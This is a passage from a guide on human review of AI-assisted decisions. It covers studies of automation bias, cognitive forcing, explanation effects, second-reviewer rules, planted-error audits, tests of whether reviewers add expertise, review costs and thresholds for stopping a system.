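Shah and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with five radiologists and five conditions, taking the majority view of the other four radiologists as the truth. When a missed disease and a false alarm counted as equally bad and radiologists could review 10 images in every 100, choosing images by the value of review produced 8.8 more correct decisions. Choosing the images closest to the decision threshold produced 7.4, choosing those where the radiologist would add most information produced 4.6, and choosing at random produced 3.9. When a missed disease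 counted as five times as bad, the first two methods did almost equally well. An organisation that cannot estimate what its reviewers will say could therefore start with cases near the threshold. The model made many mistakes, so reviewers of a better model would have less to correct.

These methods depend on who decides which errors are worse. Shah and colleagues warn that a wrong or contested decision could leave some groups with too little review, so auditors should check who gets reviewed. Also reviewing a random share of all cases, and any case in which the person affected asks for a review, would reduce the risk.

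### Judging before or after seeing the recommendation

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an early test of cognitive forcing with AI advice. In the study, 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under cognitive forcing, participants had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

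| Participants who chose the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing did not significantly improve results overall, and participants found the forced versions more complex. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that judging first works better than the other two.

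Later results conflict on whether it helps to judge before seeing the AI's advice. Judging first did not help overall in the 2026 heart-sound experiment. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge first, see the AI's advice first or work without AI. Those who judged first were less susceptible to misleading advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first did 8.9% better.

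The quality of the advice may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. Half of the recommendations in the teachers' experiment were misleading, so resisting them helped. In the clinicians' trial, the AI alone scored 87% and clinicians without it scored 75%, so resisting its advice was more likely to be a mistake. An organisation should therefore test both orders in its pilot.

Recording some first judgements is still useful. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that acceptance of a recommendation does not alone show whether someone relied on it or already agreed. Asking for a first judgement in a random tenth of cases would provide this information without slowing down the rest.

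Another option is to collect the reviewer's and the algorithm's judgements separately and combine them with a formula. *Beyond AI advice* reports that this makes decisions more accurate. Where the law requires a reviewer who can change the decision, a person would still need the power to alter the formula's result.

### What the reviewer should see

Explanations can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning from the AI increased over-reliance, while highlighting within the text had no significant effect. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

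Explanations may work better when reviewers have to do something with them. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. An organisation could, for example, require reviewers to name the fact that would most weaken the recommendation and check it in the file. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance, so it is better to require this step in doubtful cases than in every case.

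Evidence on showing the system's uncertainty is also mixed. In the meal experiment, telling participants the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain worked no better than an explanation alone. *First Impressions* cites another study in which a confidence score helped people adjust their trust. A review of medical research, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, describes a study in which showing the AI's certainty improved diagnoses, although clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain. Before displaying a confidence score, the data team should check that about 90% of recommendations with 90% confidence are right, including within smaller groups.

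The wording of a recommendation can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police in response to fictitious calls about men in a mental health crisis. A biased AI suggested the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Some participants saw an instruction to call the police, and others saw only a flag for risk of violence.

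Participants without AI showed no significant bias. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for white men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the call did not mention. With biased flags, neither difference was significant.

Flags may work partly because they influence people less, whether the advice is good or bad. Non-experts did not significantly follow flags from either the biased or the unbiased AI, so with flags they would also have lost the benefit of good advice. Clinicians did follow the unbiased AI's flags to some extent. The call summaries stated the men's race openly, which may have made participants more cautious. *Owning Decisions* argues that a description leaves the value judgement to the person but can still favour certain goals, for instance by flagging the risk of violence and not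 the risk of a police response.

On balance, descriptions are the safer default when the system may be biased and the reviewers are experts. A pilot should measure how much good advice the reviewers ignore when they are given descriptions.

### Training, time and a second reviewer

The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. The trained physicians in Pakistan still followed planted errors, so training does not remove the need to measure whether reviewers catch errors.

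Reviewers also need enough time for each case. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients when two sets of income records disagreed. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. Neither EDPS nor Gaube and colleagues gives a safe number of cases per day. The head of the reviewing staff can work one out by timing careful reviews in the pilot. If a proper review takes 12 minutes, one person can do at most 35 in seven hours without breaks.

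EDPS also suggests a second reviewer for critical decisions, who either checks the first reviewer's decision or judges the case separately at the same time. It expects separate judgements to reduce the influence of the first opinion, but gives no figures for how often either arrangement catches problems.

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends heavily on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose 400 of 2,000 yes-or-no recommendations are wrong, and each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors and overrides 10% of correct recommendations.

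| Rule | Errors caught | False overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| One reviewer decides | 240 | 160 | 320 |
| Either of two can override | 336 | 304 | 368 |
| Two must agree to override | 144 | 16 | 272 |
| A third person settles disagreements | 259 | 45 | 186 |

Letting either reviewer override the recommendation catches the most errors but leaves more errors in total than a single reviewer does. This rule makes sense only if a missed error is much worse than a false override. All of these rules will help less in practice, because people who read the same file and see the same recommendation tend to make the same mistakes.

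### Freedom to object

Reviewers who suspect that the whole system is faulty have to say so to colleagues who may have chosen or built it. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what discourages people from raising concerns about AI in *Power and Play*. They watched 16 people in three company teams and one activist group play a card game about what could go wrong with AI, then interviewed nearly all of them about real discussions at work.

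Some company employees said they would not raise certain concerns in front of managers. Others held back because colleagues might call a problem out of scope or an unlikely edge case, or because a senior engineer disagreed. One woman had heard that she was too negative and was trying to save her objections for what mattered most to her. But members of a team that played with their manager said they could speak freely.

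These interviews cannot show which arrangement prevents the most harm, but they do suggest giving reviewers a way to report a pattern to the auditors without going through their own manager. The manager should also not limit reports to a fixed list of problems, since Widder and colleagues found that internal ethics tools could narrow discussion to the questions they contained.

### Recording decisions and reasons

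For each case, the log should contain the recommendation, the reviewer's first judgement if they made one, the final decision, the reason for it and the time taken. An auditor cannot check a reason like "professional judgement", so the reason should name a fact and its source, such as a payslip that shows when Anna earned her wages.

If reviewers have to give a reason only when they override a recommendation, accepting it becomes the easier option. Requiring a short reason for a random sample of acceptances would reduce that imbalance with little extra work. Requiring a supervisor to approve every override makes overriding harder still, which may help if staff overrides are usually worse than the system's recommendations, as they were for most of the 62 bail judges.

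### Measuring the review

An override rate proves little by itself, so auditors can test reviewers by adding invented cases with wrong recommendations to the normal queue and removing them before anyone acts on them. EDPS recommends a similar method, used in X-ray security screening, to keep staff alert. Software adds fictional threats to real images at unpredictable moments, then tells screeners whether they spotted the threat.

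If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. Its approximate 95% range is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14,

or about 46% to 74%. A rise from 60% to 70% in the next test could therefore easily be chance. Narrowing the range to five points either side would take about 370 planted errors. Auditors also need invented cases with correct recommendations, to measure the false override rate.

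Planted errors cover only the mistakes that auditors think of. Auditors can find others by checking a random sample of the cases that reviewers accepted. Suppose they check 300 such cases and find no harm. If the true rate of harm were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In an organisation with 100,000 accepted cases a year, there could still be nearly 1,000 harmful decisions. If only 15 of the 300 cases came from a small group, the auditors could say with the same confidence only that the rate in that group is below about 18%.

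EDPS points out that sampling usually finds harm after it has happened, and does nothing for people whose cases aren't sampled. It recommends more sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Auditors should keep those extra cases separate when they estimate the overall rate, or give them less weight, because including them means the whole sample is no longer a simple random one.

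### Do reviewers add information?

Reviewers may know something useful even if they make worse decisions than the system. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such knowledge and applies it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whom to admit to hospital. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient but leaves out others, such as whether they take blood thinners.

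If *X* is the recorded facts, *D* the doctor's decision and *Y* whether the patient turned out to need hospital care, doctors add nothing when

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = P(*Y* | *X*).

To test this, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical, or nearly so, on the nine facts, then swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. Suppose a doctor admitted Ben, who needed care, and sent home Carl, who did not. Swapping the decisions would make both wrong. If doctors know nothing beyond the nine facts, swaps should improve accuracy about as often as they reduce it.

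Swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients in each of 1,808 pairs reduced accuracy in 66 pairs and improved it in four. It made no difference in the rest, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the doctors were using information that the score lacked. Yet a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 2 was right for 66% of patients, while the doctors were right for 55%. The rule also identified nearly as many of the patients who needed care (97%, compared with the doctors' 99%). The hospital could do better by combining the doctors' knowledge with the score than by using either alone.

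An organisation can run the same test on its reviewers by including the system's recommendation in *X*. The test needs many closely matched cases, and outcomes that staff can observe whatever the reviewer decides. It can mislead if the decision changes the outcome. A positive result shows only that reviewers know something that isn't in *X*, and that knowledge may not change which action is right.

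### What review costs

In the example with 2,000 recommendations, one reviewer who spends 12 minutes on each case works 400 hours and catches 240 errors, or one every 100 minutes, but also makes 160 false overrides. Having two people judge every case and a third settle disagreements takes about 900 hours and leaves 134 fewer errors, at nearly four extra hours for each. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Four hours would be little time to spend preventing an error in a decision about removing a child from their family, but a lot for a £20 refund.

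Review delays decisions for everyone it covers, including people the system judged correctly. An honest claimant may miss a rent payment while waiting. An organisation can pay first and check later if a mistake would be easy to reverse. When waiting is dangerous, as with a suspected bleed, the clinician may have to act on the warning before a full review.

### When to stop

The manager should set the stopping threshold before launch, before anyone has results to defend. Suppose an agency tolerates harm in 1% of accepted cases and considers 4% unacceptable. Each month, auditors examine 300 accepted cases at random, and the agency stops the system if they find eight or more harmful decisions. If the true rate is 1%, the agency will stop the system by mistake in about one month in a hundred. If the rate rises to 4%, the agency will detect the rise within the month about nine times in ten. With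 a threshold of four harmful decisions, it would detect the rise more reliably but would also stop an acceptable system about one month in three.

The organisation should set separate thresholds for the catch rate on planted errors and for the gap between groups. Some events, such as a death the system may have caused, should stop its use immediately while auditors investigate. The officer who decides whether to stop the system should not depend on its savings to meet a budget.

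Staff must also be able to work when the system stops. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. If staff decide a random share of cases each month without seeing any recommendation, they maintain their skills, and auditors can check whether the system still improves on unaided decisions.
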